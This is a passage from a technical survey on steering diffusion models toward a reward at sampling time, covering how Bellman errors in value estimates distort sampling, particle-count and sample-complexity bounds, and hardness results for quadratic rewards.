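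If the Bellman error is the same at every state of a given noise level, it changes only the normalising constant. The earlier critic, with an error of 0.01 at every state and level, overestimates the values at the noisiest level by 0.5, but its samples still follow the correct distribution.

Only differences in error between states affect sampling. In the bicycle example, using plain values gives Bellman errors of −0.42 at U and −0.71 at W. The difference multiplies the odds of visiting W by 0.31, which accounts for the earlier drop in image C's share from 91% to 81%. No guidance setting removes this error, but with SMC and the same plain values, C's share approaches 91% as K grows.

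Karczewski and colleagues derive a formula for the distance between two tilts. Let p* be the pretrained distribution tilted by r and p̂ the same distribution tilted by an approximate reward r̂. With the temperature written out,

KL(p̂ ‖ p*) = (1/β²) ∫₀¹ s Var_s(r̂ − r) ds

where Var_s is the variance under the tilt by (1 − s)r + s r̂. If r and r̂ are jointly Gaussian under the pretrained model, the variance doesn't depend on s, and the divergence is Var(r̂ − r)/(2β²).

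In that case, an approximate reward that explains 90% of the variance in r removes 90% of the divergence between the pretrained model and the target. The remaining 10% can still be large. With a reward standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.25, the original divergence is 8, so 0.8 remains.

The formula for reward errors also applies to value errors. Single-trajectory guidance tilts the distribution over whole paths by r(x_0) + Σ B_t(x_t), so the sum of the Bellman errors replaces r̂ − r. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.01 at each of 50 steps, β = 0.25 and the Gaussian assumption holds. If the errors are independent, the divergence between path distributions is 0.04. If each path has the same error at every step, it is 2.0. In both cases, the divergence between the distributions of finished images can't be larger than the path divergence. An estimator that overrates the same kind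 of image at every noise level is therefore much more harmful than one whose errors vary at random.

### How small the Bellman error must be

In *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, Zhu and Lu (2026) prove how the compute needed depends on the Bellman error. They study language-model reasoning, where a state is a partly written answer, but the SMC results use only general properties of a step-by-step sampler.

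The estimated h-function ĥ is assumed to change by at most a factor of L in one step and, at every state, to match its own average at the next step to within a factor of 1 + ε. The second assumption limits the size of the Bellman error to β log(1 + ε), or about βε when ε is small.

Zhu and Lu first prove lower bounds for samplers that can only draw next steps from the pretrained model and query ĥ. If only the limit L is assumed, some problems take on the order of L^(2T/3) operations to get within a total variation distance of 1/3 of the target. In the proof's example, one of L^(2T/3) possible opening sequences is hidden. The estimate stays constant until the opening is complete. It then rises by a factor of L per step if the opening is the hidden one, and falls by the same factor otherwise. More than half of the target's probability is on sequences that begin with the hidden opening, but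 the sampler can find that opening only by trial and error.

Adding the limit on the Bellman error reduces the bound to (1 + ε)^(2T/3), which is still exponential in T if ε is fixed. (The printed proof uses 1 + ε as the number of choices per step, which works only if 1 + ε is a whole number. Hiding a group of openings instead of a single one appears to fix this.) The hard cases are artificial trees of choices, so they don't show that ordinary image rewards are this difficult.

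In the other direction, Zhu and Lu show that SMC with pretrained moves gets within a distance d of the target if

K ≥ L⁶ T (1 + ε)^(6(T−1)) / (2d)

If ε is about 1/T, the exponential factor stays below a constant and the total work is polynomial in T, but the particle counts are still large. With T = 50, L = 2 and d = 0.1, the formula gives 16,000 particles for ε = 0, 5.4 million for ε = 0.02 and 3 × 10²⁷ for ε = 0.2. These counts are sufficient, but far fewer particles may be enough. At β = 0.25, ε = 0.02 requires a Bellman error of at most about 0.005 at every state, and a lower temperature requires a smaller error.

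For single-trajectory guidance, Zhu and Lu bound the distance from the target by 2Tε. This doesn't prove their remark that such guidance needs a perfect value to reach arbitrary accuracy, because an upper bound can't show that an error must occur. The error does persist in the bicycle example, but an imperfect value can still give exact samples when its Bellman errors are uniform.

Single trajectories can be corrected without running many particles together. Zhu and Lu generate one guided path after another and use a Metropolis–Hastings test to decide whether each new path replaces the current one. With exactly tilted steps, the acceptance probability is

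min(1, exp((Σ B_t(current) − Σ B_t(new))/β))

so the test tends to reject the paths that guidance visits too often. The normalising constants in B_t are usually unknown, but the method also works with M candidates per step, as in SVDD at a positive temperature. It uses the average of ĥ over the candidates as the constant, and the test remains exact because it accounts for the random choice of candidates.

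When ε is about 1/T, the number of paths needed grows with log(1/d), while the SMC bound grows with 1/d. The proof uses on the order of T² candidates per step, far more than the 5 to 20 that Li and colleagues recommend for SVDD.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) also concerns language models and starts from the same problem, which is that small errors in the scores of partial answers can build up over many steps. Its sampler can backtrack and undo earlier choices. Zhu and Lu list the same order of running time for it as for their method, but note that it needs a rough estimate of L(1 + ε).

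### From training data to samples

For rewards between −R and R, the basic rejection sampler from Madhow and colleagues may need up to exp(2R/β) proposals per step, or about 3,000 when R = 1 and β = 0.25.

Their learned threshold reduces this number by always accepting states whose value exceeds it. Those states then appear less often than they should, so the threshold must be high enough that few proposals exceed it. Madhow and colleagues prove that, for a mixture of Gaussians, the soft value varies little within a low-noise step. A threshold only slightly above the typical value is then enough. On a diffusion language model with a fixed prompt, the method matched best-of-N with 20% to 40% fewer model queries.

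How much training data does an accurate critic need? Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, answer this for a network-free case, in which a linear model with fixed features predicts exp(r/β). They assume a bounded reward and a linear model that can represent the exact answer. To get a typical value error of at most e at every noise level, it is then enough to have on the order of (1/e²) log(T/e) pairs of noisy and clean samples. The resulting distance from the target is at most

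exp(D/β) √T e / (2β)

where D is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward. With D = 1, β = 0.25 and T = 50, a distance of 0.1 requires e ≈ 0.00013. The factor 1/e² is then about 60 million, before a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Halving β raises 1/e² by a factor of about 12,000.

This bound grows with √T, while the bound of Zhu and Lu grows with T, but the two measure different errors. Liang and Yu average the error in the value itself over the states the pretrained model visits, whereas Zhu and Lu use the worst Bellman error at any state. Liang and Yu's guarantee also assumes exactly tilted steps, so it leaves out the error from using a finite number of candidates or particles.

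One approach adds a penalty mainly to avoid bad samples. The penalty is based on conditional value-at-risk, the average outcome in the worst part of the distribution, such as the worst 20%. For a fixed reward threshold, the method is still exponential tilting, but with a modified reward that falls more steeply below the threshold. A one-dimensional search finds the threshold.

On a two-dimensional test, this version of SVDD reduced the average cost of the worst 20% from 1.34 to 1.02. It also reduced the overall average from 0.71 to 0.59, which the penalty isn't designed to do. The modified reward is five times as steep in the bad region and flat elsewhere, so part of the gain may come from a stronger pull at the same β.

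### Rewards that are hard even with a perfect model

Better estimators can't always solve the problem. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, assume a pretrained model with an exact score at every noise level, and ask which rewards allow sampling in a time that grows polynomially with the dimension. The same team extends the analysis to other rewards and to Wasserstein penalties in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026). Both papers assume bounded data. Their main results are:

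| Reward | KL penalty (tilted distribution) | Wasserstein penalty, squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Efficient | Efficient |
| Convex, depends on k directions | Efficient for small k | Efficient for small k |
| Convex quadratic in many directions | Hard in the worst case | Not covered |
| Concave quadratic in one direction | Hard in the worst case | Efficient |

For a linear reward g·x_0, completing the square in the noising Gaussian gives the exact tilted score:

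∇ log p*_t(x) = g/(βa_t) + s_t(x + b_t² g/(βa_t))

where s_t is the pretrained score. A sampler can therefore get the exact correction by calling the denoiser at a shifted input. In the two-peaked example, a reward of 1 for +1 and 0 for −1 is linear with slope ½. At x_t = 0, with b_t = 1 and β = 1, the formula gives 0.5 + s_t(0.5) = 0.5 − 0.04 = 0.46, which matches the exact value gradient.

Karczewski and colleagues use the same idea for rewards that are linear in an image's CLIP embedding, with a model that generates the image and its embedding together. On ImageNet, moderate tilts matched the aesthetic score of the best of 16 samples with the compute needed for one. The method needs the denoiser to be accurate at the shifted inputs, which may be far from its training inputs at high noise or under strong tilts. FK steering avoids the shift and gave more realistic images under strong tilts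 when it used the predicted embedding, but it took about ten times as much compute.

Even a concave quadratic reward that depends on only one direction can make the problem hard. Moitra and colleagues prove this using the partition problem, the problem of deciding whether d whole numbers can each be given a plus or minus sign so that they sum to zero. No known algorithm solves this quickly for all inputs.

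Let w be the vector of numbers, and let each coordinate of x_0 be −1 or +1 with equal probability under the pretrained distribution. This is the two-peaked example repeated d times, so its score is easy to compute exactly. Set β = 1 and let the reward be −(d + 5)(w·x_0)². A choice of signs that balances the numbers has reward 0, and every other choice has reward at most −(d + 5).

There are at most 2^d unbalanced choices, each with a relative weight of at most exp(−(d + 5)), so if a balanced choice exists, the tilted distribution gives the balanced choices at least 99.5% of the probability. A fast sampler would solve the partition problem by drawing a sample and checking its sum. Even a rough estimate of the soft value at pure noise would also solve it, because that value is at least −(d − 1) log 2 if a balanced choice exists and at most −(d + 5) otherwise.

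This reward has the same form as the log-likelihood of a single linear measurement with Gaussian noise, so this difficulty arises in the simplest setting for DPS. However, the proof relies on numbers that can be exponentially large in d, so it doesn't rule out an algorithm whose running time also grows polynomially with the size of the reward's coefficients. Moitra and colleagues think such an algorithm is unlikely.

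Convex quadratics are easier because they can be broken into linear rewards. For a vector l,

exp(½(l·x_0)²) = E[exp(z l·x_0)], with z drawn from N(0, 1)

The tilted distribution is therefore a mixture of linear tilts, one for each z. A sampler can choose z with the right probability and then use the exact score for that linear tilt. The running time grows exponentially with the number of directions in the quadratic.

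For other convex rewards that depend on k directions, the algorithm in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* covers the k-dimensional space with a grid of points and takes the tangent plane to r/β at each one. The planes combine into an upper bound on r/β whose tilt is a mixture of linear tilts. The algorithm samples from this mixture and corrects the difference with rejection sampling.

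If r/β has a slope of at most S and the k coordinates lie within a distance ρ of the origin, the method needs at most (1 + 4Sρ)^k planes. With S = ρ = 1, this limit is 25 planes for k = 2 and almost 10 million for k = 10. Lowering β strengthens alignment but also increases S, which raises the limit.

A Wasserstein penalty changes which rewards are easy to handle. As with Wasserstein-tilted flow maps, the sampler maximises the reward minus a transport cost, here a multiple of the squared distance from a pretrained sample. This optimisation is simple when the reward is concave, so the partition example is no longer an obstacle. However, the resulting samples can leave the pretrained distribution. One of the paper's examples has two equally likely clusters at −2 and 2 and a concave reward that peaks at 2. Tilting at β = 1 puts about 89% of the samples in the cluster at 2, whereas the paper's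 transport version moves the cluster at −2 to 0, where the pretrained density is about 3% of its peak.
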